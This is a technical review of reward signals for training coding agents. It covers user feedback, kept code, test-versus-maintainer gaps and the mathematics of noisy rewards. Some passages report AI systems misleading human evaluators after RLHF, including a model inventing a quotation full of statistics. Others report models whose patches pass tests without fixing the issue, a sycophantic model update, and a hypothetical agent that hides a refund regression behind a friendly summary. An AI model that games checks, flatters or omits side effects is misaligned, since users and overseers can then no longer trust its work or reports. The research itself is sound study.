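Using the complaint raised the MT-Bench scores and lowered the WildBench scores. Data from LMSYS also lowered the WildBench scores, and it raised the MT-Bench scores only slightly for Vicuna and not at all for Mistral. The WildBench scores may have fallen because the requests in that benchmark state clearly what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

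The closest test of training on a reward, rather than imitating improved answers, used KTO to encourage answers that users had praised and discourage those they had complained about. Vicuna's MT-Bench score hardly changed and its WildBench score fell. Mistral improved, but much less than it did by imitating GPT-4o-mini.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the feedback is valuable but automatic judges fail to recognise this. They first removed complaints that wouldn't apply to other people asking the same question, which ruled out about half. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, the original recipe wasn't wrong, and a developer who penalised the model for it would be penalising a failure to guess one person's tastes.

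Two models then revised 1,000 answers from real conversations, once with the complaint and once without it. A judge model that saw the complaint decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. Including the complaint raised the share of fixed answers from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

In a second comparison, the judge chose the better revision without seeing the complaint. Even when only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The researchers found that complaints led to more changes in content, while the judge tended to favour improvements in style.

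The evidence from real conversations is weak because people often disagreed with the judge about whether a problem had been fixed. Cohen's kappa was only 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The test also favours feedback, since a model that has seen a complaint is more likely to address it, even if the complaint is wrong.

The team's other experiment is more convincing. The researchers planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, so they knew what needed fixing. Kappa was 0.81. Feedback that explained the fix raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. The judge preferred the revision written with feedback in 54.6% of the cases where only that revision had removed the error.

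The two sets of findings are compatible. A complaint can help a model repair one answer without teaching it to answer new questions better, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only revision. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they haven't shown that it does. Biased judging also doesn't fully explain the earlier drop on WildBench, because the same GPT-4 judge recorded gains on MT-Bench.

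Converting a complaint into a single number discards much of its useful information. In the planted-error experiment, explaining the fix raised the small model's success rate by 32 percentage points, while saying only that the answer was wrong raised it by 10. A negative reward contains no more information than the statement that the answer was wrong. This is a problem for any system that scores follow-up messages, as *OpenClaw-RL* does.

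### Mouse movements and gaze

Even users who don't reply may reveal a preference by how they read. Chang and colleagues paid crowd workers to question chatbots about topics of their choice, and recorded their mouse movements and, through webcams, their gaze. In 695 comparisons between two answers, a reward model given only the text predicted the worker's choice 55% of the time, little better than chance. One that used the mouse and gaze data reached 64%. People tend to finish reading answers they like, and they have to scroll to read long ones.

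The researchers used these predictions to train eight small models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. Scores from an automatic judge improved by an average of 0.12 points on a ten-point scale with the text-only reward model, and by 0.35 with one that also used mouse movements. Adding gaze data made the reward model better at predicting preferences but reduced the improvement to 0.19, possibly because webcam tracking is imprecise.

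This method would be hard to use for agents. The reward model needs a record of someone reading the answer, so it can't score attempts that nobody has seen. An agent's user may read only a short final message after dozens of tool calls. A user might also linger over a message because it was confusing. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track people without consent.

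### Faults in code that users keep

Cursor's Keep Rate is more informative than the keypress that accepts an edit, because users have had time to run the code. But a user may keep an edit they haven't checked, or one whose flaws aren't worth the time to fix.

In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in commits, the changes that developers save to a project's history. The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code and 55.9% in sessions where a person wrote part of it. A reward for kept code would favour the sessions in which the agent wrote practically everything. But those sessions introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per committed line as the shared ones, and 3.8 times as many as sessions in which people wrote all the code. Baumann and colleagues note that users may have kept more because they checked less.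 The vulnerability counts come from an automatic scanner, and the sessions may have involved different kinds of work, so the comparison doesn't prove that less checking led to more vulnerabilities.

Users discover some faults only after the agent has been rewarded. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Intel's librealsense project in which Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined it. A maintainer fixed the resulting error over three weeks later. Across 302,600 commits by AI assistants, automatic checks found 484,366 issues, and 22.7% of those the researchers tracked were still present in the latest version. About nine in ten issues were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. Users have little reason to remove such code while it works, so the agent would still be rewarded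 for writing it.

Waiting longer before giving the reward would catch more faults, but it would also penalise good code. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines of human and agent code in open-source projects. Among the lines that were changed, the median time before the change was about 40 days, or nearly 200 of Composer's five-hour training cycles. Of the commits that changed agents' code, 35.6% fixed bugs, while 38.3% made improvements or added features. A reward based on survival would count the original code as a failure in both cases.

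Developers would also have to decide what counts as survival. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same researchers made 22 comparisons across projects between human code and code from Devin, an autonomous agent. In 15 of them, Devin's code appeared to be changed significantly sooner when the analysis treated every line as independent. Only three still showed this after the researchers accounted for how often one commit changes many lines in the same project. An agent that makes a few very large changes could likewise look good or bad depending on whether the reward counts lines or whole edits.

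## The same work judged by tests and by people

Suppose a shop's order software charges the wrong total when a customer enters a discount code twice. A coding agent finds the cause and fixes the bug in 12 steps, and every test passes. But the function it rewrote also calculates refunds, which no test covers, and refunds now come out too low. In its final message, the agent thanks the user for the clear report, explains the cause of the bug in two friendly sentences and doesn't mention refunds.

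In another attempt at the same task, the agent takes 20 steps because it checks the function's other uses in the program and keeps refunds working. Its final message is a dry list of changed files.

Both attempts get a test reward of 1. If each step subtracts 0.01 from that reward, the 12-step fix, which broke refunds, scores 0.88 and the 20-step fix scores 0.80. Most users wouldn't rate either attempt, but those who did would probably prefer the friendly message. Both edits would still be in the project a week later, because the shop processes refunds at the end of the month. None of these signals favours the better fix, and adding them together would increase the worse one's lead.

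### Patches that maintainers would refuse

A programmer who knew the order software might have spotted the problem by reading the patch. Open-source projects rely on such programmers, called maintainers, to decide which changes to merge. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid four maintainers to review 296 patches written by five models for SWE-bench Verified tasks (METR, 2026). Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch.

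The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which had once been merged, and accepted only 68%. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

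The maintainers could give three main reasons for refusing a patch: it didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code was poor. Many refusals were for functional errors, as The Decoder also noted, so taste doesn't fully explain the gap. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor but also had more patches that passed without fixing the issue. Poor code became a more common reason with Claude 4 Opus, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

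The reviews found few patches that the tests had wrongly rejected. Maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a mergeable patch for only one issue. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. But METR's sample was small and not random, and a correct patch that was too untidy to merge wouldn't have counted as wrongly rejected.

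METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write mergeable patches, because the models, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments. This limitation matters less for comparing rewards, since a test reward in training also goes to a patch that nobody has commented on. A more serious limitation is that the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

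The 68% baseline also shows that a maintainer's verdict would be a noisy reward, since it would reject about a third of the changes that the same projects had already accepted. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so much of that disagreement was about finishing touches. But when METR counted any patch above that 80% mark as a success, the models still scored only about half as well as they did on the tests, so finishing touches can't explain the gap between the test results and the maintainers' verdicts.

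### Turning a maintainer's standards into a score

Maintainers could not review millions of training attempts, but they can write down what they would check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition, the company behind Devin, built this way. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing the criteria a patch would have to meet before they would merge it.

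Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files the agent may change, or have a language model review the code against the maintainer's instructions. The agent's own tests must also fail on the old code, as SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests do. For open-ended tasks, a language model adapts the reference tests to the names the agent chose. That would help with tasks like the pylint one, whose tests require a particular function name.

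Some criteria are "blockers", meaning a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed even one. Such a patch scores 0, and any other patch's score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

One task was to write a helper function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the helper for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed the helper to write warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made splitting warnings this way a reason to block the change.

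Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the agent should infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if the user reports a bug in one part of the program and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. A criterion like this could have caught the broken refunds.

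The stricter standard separated models that had looked similar. Between versions 1.1 and 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5% and Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, widening the gap between them from 10 points to 28. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model, released in November 2026, scored 49.1%, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1.

Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% implies that at least 49.1% of its attempts cleared every blocker, because a patch that fails one scores 0 and no patch can score above 100%. The true share is probably higher. The score doesn't measure how many patches maintainers would merge. It also combines functional errors with design faults, so it can't be used to tell whether the gap METR found between tests and maintainers has narrowed.

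Maintainers also miss faults. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and Cognition often found subtle edge cases when reviewing the original code. In one case, an agent found a security vulnerability in that code.

### Wrong answers that people approve

People judging a model's work make more mistakes when they have little time, and training the model on human feedback can increase those mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks where they could check the answers independently. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

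For the questions, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose two because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

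Real people then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The 35 people who evaluated answers to questions had three minutes for each one. The ten students who evaluated programs had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
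|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't getting careless. But the wrong programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One wrong program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. On one question, the trained model made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

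The programming reward in this paper was a tool outcome, though people often cite the paper as evidence against human feedback. The two simple tests correlated with a person's verdict at 0.59, almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The full set of tests, about 34 per problem, correlated at only 0.49. A reviewer with ten minutes therefore judged programs much as a weak test suite would, and training on either could teach the same bad habits.

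Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers and on the full test suites. Correctness rose, and these models' wrong outputs misled people far less often than those of the models trained on the flawed rewards. Yet approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. A developer choosing between the two kinds of model by approval alone could easily pick the worse one.

The experiment used seven-billion-parameter models and strict time limits, so its percentages don't apply to current agents or to users who work with the code for days. The general problem appeared in a real product seven months later, when users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the GPT-4o update that turned out to be sycophantic.

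### Developers who felt faster

Users can also misjudge how much an agent helped them, even on work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR with 16 programmers. They listed 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

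Before starting the tasks, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

The participants' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, with or without AI, so they weren't simply bad at estimating time. They specifically misjudged the benefit of AI. Some said that working with it took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

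A general belief that AI helps would probably do little damage to training, because training only has to rank attempts. The belief matters more when a company uses satisfaction to decide whether its agent saves people time.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) ran a second trial, starting in August 2025, that covered over 800 tasks by 57 programmers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The newcomers were an estimated 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower).

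METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed much of the work where people expected AI to help most.

Programmers seem to have some ability to predict which tasks AI will speed up more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks.

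People's own estimates remain much higher than the trial's. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, respondents reported a median of only 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question's wording. The two measures can differ because an agent might quickly build a dashboard that people didn't need much, which improves speed far more than value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial.

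### What each signal detects

The table shows what each signal can usually detect in an agent's work. It leaves out step count, which measures effort and detects none of these things. Side effects are changes outside the requested work, such as a deleted file or an altered setting.

| | Tests | User rating | Edit kept after a week | Maintainer's review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Yes, for tested behaviour | Obvious failures | Failures the user runs into | Often, but misses subtle errors |
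| Untested regressions | No | Only if visible at once | If they appear within the week | Sometimes |
| Intent | Only what the tests cover | Yes, mixed with mood and taste | Partly | The project's needs, less often one user's |
| Maintainability | No | Rarely | Only if it causes trouble within the week | Yes |
| Tone | No | Yes, often too strongly | No | Not usually considered |
| Side effects | Only if a test checks for them | If the user notices | Rarely | Those visible in the patch |
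| Late-appearing faults | No | No | No | Some, by anticipating them |

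## What random errors in the reward do to the agent

Tests and people both score some of an agent's work incorrectly. An agent can't learn to exploit random errors, but they still weaken the signal it learns from. A short calculation shows by how much, and why developers may need far more user ratings than test results to teach an agent the same thing.

### How errors shrink the signal

Two numbers describe a reward with random errors: the false positive rate (FPR) and the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of good work that gets the reward. A perfect verifier has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.

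Suppose a share $p$ of the agent's attempts are good. The average reward is then

$$\bar r = p\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR} = \mathrm{FPR} + p\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$$

Training compares each attempt with this average. Subtracting it from TPR gives the average advantage of a good attempt, and subtracting it from FPR gives that of a bad one:

$$\text{good: } J(1-p), \qquad \text{bad: } -Jp, \qquad \text{where } J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

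With a perfect verifier, the two advantages would be $1-p$ and $-p$. Random errors therefore multiply both by $J$, which statisticians call Youden's index. $J$ is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that rewards good and bad work equally often, and negative for one that rewards bad work more often than good.

In an example with invented rates, tests pass 95% of good attempts and 30% of bad ones, so $J$ is 0.65. Users give a thumbs-up to 70% of good attempts and 40% of bad ones, so $J$ is 0.30. If a quarter of the agent's attempts are good, a perfect verifier would give those attempts an average advantage of +0.75. The tests would give them +0.49 and the ratings +0.23.

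GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, which the errors change too. The average gap between a good and a bad attempt is then $J/\sigma$.

### Learning, drifting and unlearning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to predict how an agent's success rate changes during training. In the simplest version of their model, the agent's answers to a task are either good or bad, and the share of good ones changes at the rate

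$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Above zero, the agent improves. At zero, it drifts without learning anything. Below zero, training makes it worse, and more training makes it worse still.

The researchers tested this by training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program's tests, then flipped some of the results at random, independently for each attempt. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 updates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first try.

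| $J$ | Bad programs rewarded | Good programs rejected | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The gains are roughly proportional to $J$. At $J = 0.7$ the model made 73% of the progress it made with correct rewards, and at $J = 0.3$ it made 40% or 23%, depending on the kind of error. In the last row, a $J$ only slightly below zero destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Part of that fall may come from answer length, since a deteriorating model can write longer answers and the software gave 0 to any answer over the length limit.

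The two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 show that false positives do more harm than false negatives under this fixed budget. The difference is only 1.4 points, but $J/\sigma$, the gap between good and bad attempts, predicts it. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, this gap is 1.56 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 when they are all false positives. Every rewarded program is good when the errors are all false negatives, but 83% are bad when the errors are all false positives, because there are so many bad programs to reward by mistake.

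By the same formula, the two kinds of error are equally harmful when the agent succeeds half the time, and false negatives do more harm when it succeeds more often. Rad and colleagues connect their result to the speed of learning late in training, but that part of their theory implies the opposite. It predicts that the remaining failures shrink in proportion to $1/t^2$ without false negatives but only $1/t$ with them. The finding that false positives do more harm is therefore best read as a result about agents that mostly fail.

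### Slower or permanently worse

The paper's title refers to whether errors change only the rate of learning or also its final outcome. In the theory, the agent eventually reaches a perfect score with any positive $J$. At a success rate of around 50%, a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of updates needed. At the same $J$, with equal rates of false positives and false negatives, an agent that already succeeds 98% of the time improves about six times more slowly than with correct rewards, so the last few failures take longest to remove.

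Training stopped after two passes through the problems, so the experiments don't show whether the accuracies would eventually meet. The theory also leaves out the common penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this penalty, random errors lower the final accuracy however long training lasts. The model still ends up better than it started if $J$ is positive.

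The reason is that errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, so the two balance closer to the starting model. Without division by the standard deviation, the odds of a good attempt settle at

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{J/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting success rate and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. For an agent that starts at 20%, with $\beta$ at an illustrative 0.1, a perfect reward leads to a success rate of almost 100%. The invented tests lead to 99.4% and the invented ratings to 83%. A weak penalty therefore makes moderate errors nearly harmless in the long run, while a low $J$ still has a lasting cost.

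### Counting the attempts

A smaller signal also takes longer to stand out from chance. Suppose developers compare the average reward of $n$ good attempts with that of $n$ bad ones. The two averages should differ by $J$, but each varies from sample to sample. For the expected difference to be $z$ standard errors above zero, they need

$$n = z^2\,\frac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})+\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{J^2}$$

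attempts of each kind. With the invented rates and two standard errors, the numbers are:

| | Tests | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| $J$ | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Scored attempts needed of each kind | 2.4 | 20 |
| Sessions needed of each kind if users rate 1 in 100 | – | 2,000 |

Ratings need about eight times as many scored attempts as tests, and about 800 times as many sessions because most sessions go unrated. Much of the difference arises because $J$ is squared, so halving $J$ alone would quadruple the number of attempts. The calculation also favors ratings, because it treats the users who rate as a random sample of all users.

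Task difficulty also adds noise to ratings. Tests can compare several attempts at the same task, but a user usually sees only one attempt, which may have succeeded only because the task was easy.

For example, suppose an agent solves half its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. With a perfect reward, comparing each attempt with the overall average of 50% gives a variance of 0.25, while comparing it with the average for the same task gives 0.09, so a single-attempt signal needs nearly three times as much data. With the invented ratings, the increase would be only about 6%, because errors in the ratings add more variance than differences in task difficulty do. The lack of repeated attempts would therefore matter more if the ratings were more accurate.

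### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often a verifier errs, they can adjust the rewards to compensate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two ways to do so. The backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r-\mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

With the invented test rates, a pass becomes (1 − 0.30)/0.65 = 1.08 and a fail becomes (0 − 0.30)/0.65 = −0.46. Good attempts pass 95% of the time, so their average corrected reward is 0.95 × 1.08 − 0.05 × 0.46 = 1. Bad attempts pass 30% of the time, so their average is 0.30 × 1.08 − 0.70 × 0.46 = 0. These averages match the rewards a perfect verifier would have given.

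The correction still leaves individual rewards wrong, and it makes each mistake larger. With the invented ratings, a thumbs-up becomes 2.0 and a thumbs-down −1.33. Dividing by $J$ enlarges the signal and the random variation by the same factor, so the number of attempts needed stays the same. If one pair of error rates applies to every task, the correction mostly just raises the learning rate. It is more useful when training includes a penalty for drifting, because it restores the balance between reward and penalty that the errors upset.

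The forward correction needs only the false negative rate (FNR), which is 1 − TPR. It multiplies the direction that would make an attempt more probable by FNR after a pass and by FNR − 1 after a fail. For the invented tests, these weights are +0.05 and −0.95. Good attempts then get an average weight of 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0, and bad attempts get 0.30 × 0.05 − 0.70 × 0.95 = −0.65, which is −$J$. The expected update points in the same direction as with perfect rewards, and the correction doesn't require dividing by a small number.

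Neither correction has any effect if developers apply it before GRPO's normalization, which cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. If three of eight attempts pass, the original rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of +1.29 and −0.77. The corrected rewards of 1.08 and −0.46 have a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.74, so they give the same advantages.

Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected numbers directly in the update. For the backward correction, they subtract the average of the other attempts and divide by a fixed number instead of the group's standard deviation. For the forward correction, they don't subtract a group average, so eight failed attempts at the same task each get −0.95 instead of 0. The update then makes all eight attempts less likely, even though the group contains no example of what would have worked.

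### Estimating the rates during training

Developers rarely know the error rates in advance, and the rates may change as the agent improves. Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose a checker accepts 60 answers and rejects 40, and the language model overturns a quarter of the sampled rejections. An estimated 10 of the 40 rejections are then false negatives, and the false negative rate is 10/(60 + 10), or about 14%. The estimate assumes that all 60 accepted answers are correct, which is reasonable for a strict mathematics checker but not for a weak test suite.

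With this estimate, the forward correction raised four small models' average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. Accepting every answer whose rejection the second model had overturned worked less well, and for three of the four models it was worse than using the uncorrected checker. Using the second model's verdicts as the whole reward was worse for all four. A Llama model trained this way scored 8.7%, down from 12.6% before training.

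El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from data, then applied a similar correction to the models' rewards. Accuracy rose by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code.

Overestimating the error rates can be worse than underestimating them. In tests with deliberately wrong estimates, the backward correction performed worse as the assumed $J$ shrank, because it divides by $J$ and a smaller divisor magnifies every error. The forward correction's results hardly changed.

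### How much error training tolerates

Some experiments suggest that training barely needs a correction. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, so that correct answers to those questions scored 0 and wrong ones 1. This left $J$ at only 0.2. According to Gupta and Joshi, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were flipped.

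*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports similar tolerance in an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. In the main experiment, each group of 16 attempts had a fixed chance of having all its test results flipped. The best average score, roughly the share of tests passed, was 90.0% without errors, 89.6% with 20% of groups flipped, 88.0% with 30%, 81.7% with 40% and 59.9% with 50%.

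The small losses are uncertain because every evaluation used the same 90 problems. At a 20% flip rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 1.2. At a 50% flip rate, $J$ is zero, yet the model still finished well above its untrained score of 48.7%. The software never flipped a small penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code, so the model could still learn the format. Some of the improvement in experiments like this comes from learning how to present an answer.

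Flipping the rewards of individual attempts did more damage than flipping those of whole groups. The best score was 86.4% when each attempt had a 10% chance of being flipped, compared with 89.1% when 10% of groups were flipped. $J$ is 0.8 in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. With 16 attempts per group, flipping attempts independently leaves only 19% of groups without an error, while flipping whole groups leaves 90%.

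The difference is probably largest on tasks the model has nearly mastered. If all 16 attempts are good and the whole group's rewards are flipped, every attempt still gets the same reward and nothing changes. If only one attempt's reward is flipped, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of −3.87, and the update pushes hard against a good answer.

Plesner and colleagues also varied false positives and false negatives separately, but their design can't show which are worse. For each group of attempts, they decided at random whether to fail all the good results and, separately, whether to pass all the bad ones. If only one of these happened, every attempt scored the same and there was no update. If both happened, the ranking was reversed. Swapping the two error rates leaves the chances of these outcomes unchanged, so the experiment neither supports nor contradicts the finding that false positives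 do more harm.

### Wrong labels that repeat

Zhu and Kang (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about wrong rewards in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They started from a result in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), where a model trained entirely on incorrect answer keys came within 5% of one trained on correct keys. The incorrect keys were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, that a checker had marked wrong.

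Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of these keys and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers and the original key listed only one. In others, the checker had failed to match an equivalent form of the answer. They used GPT-5 Pro to find every valid answer to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong keys with those answers, and refined the process by inspecting samples by hand. At least 16.4% of the keys were correct. Removing them left 12,769 problems with keys that really were wrong.

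Training the same Qwen model on these problems left its accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct keys did. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. When it had several tries at each problem, it solved fewer than before training. The loss in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

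The second experiment used errors that people had made. BIRD is a collection of questions paired with database queries in the language SQL, and Zhu and Kang corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 sampled pairs. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters trained on both versions. They scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the uncorrected version than on the corrected one, on a benchmark whose errors had also been corrected.

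Changing the training method didn't help. Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to standard GRPO with half the mathematics answer keys wrong, including the forward correction with the true error rates supplied. None improved accuracy by more than two points on every benchmark, and all scored at least 3.1 points below standard GRPO with correct keys. On the database questions, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected data.

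### What decides the damage

These results differ mainly in the type of error. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, all bad programs had the same chance of an undeserved reward, so no particular mistake was favored. A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the wrong keys were also answers the model already tended to give. The model earned 149% more reward from them than from correct keys, and its answers became less varied.

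Average error rates also hide the problem. When half the answer keys are wrong, $J$ is close to 1 on the questions with correct keys and negative on the rest, where a correct answer never matches the key. A correction based on the average error rates strengthens the signal equally on both halves. To avoid this, it would have to identify the questions with wrong keys, and developers could then fix those keys directly.

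| Source | Error | Model | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Rewards flipped for 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8 |
| Lv and colleagues | Rewards flipped for 30% of questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Training collapsed |
| Plesner and colleagues | 20% of groups flipped | Qwen3 8B | 0.4 |
| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of attempts flipped | Qwen3 8B | 3.6 |
| Rad and colleagues | 20% false positives, 10% false negatives | Qwen2.5-3B | 2.2 |
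| Zhu and Kang | All answer keys wrong | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.5–10 |
| Zhu and Kang | Human errors in 62% of database tasks | Five larger models | 5.7–12.1 |

The effect of random errors also depends on the model. Llama collapsed at a 30% flip rate even though $J$ was still 0.4, which the theory doesn't predict. Qwen's mathematics models can improve even when the reward carries no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

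One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but any reward looks effective when the model already knows some of the answers. This weakens the wider evidence for tolerance of random reward errors, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model in Gupta and Joshi's survey used one from the Qwen family.

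The amount of training and its settings explain some of the remaining differences. Rad and colleagues used no penalty for drifting, so their model might have closed its 2.2-point gap with more updates. El Mansouri and colleagues used the penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, but not clipping, which usually limits how far one update can change the model's probabilities. Random flips lowered their models' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. In a short follow-up, restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points, so the larger losses were partly due to an unusually fragile setup.

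### How random the errors of tests and users are

None of these experiments closely resembles the training of a coding agent. Most of them used mathematics questions or short programming tasks that the model completed in a single response. The database experiment comes nearest, because the model could run a query, look at the result and revise the query over several turns. Errors in the reward made the model considerably worse in that experiment.

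A test suite's errors are more systematic than random. The pylint tests, for example, reject every good fix that lacks a particular function name, and running more attempts doesn't average that error out. $J$ may be close to zero for such a task even if the average over all tasks is high, so the average makes the test suite's errors look less harmful than they are.

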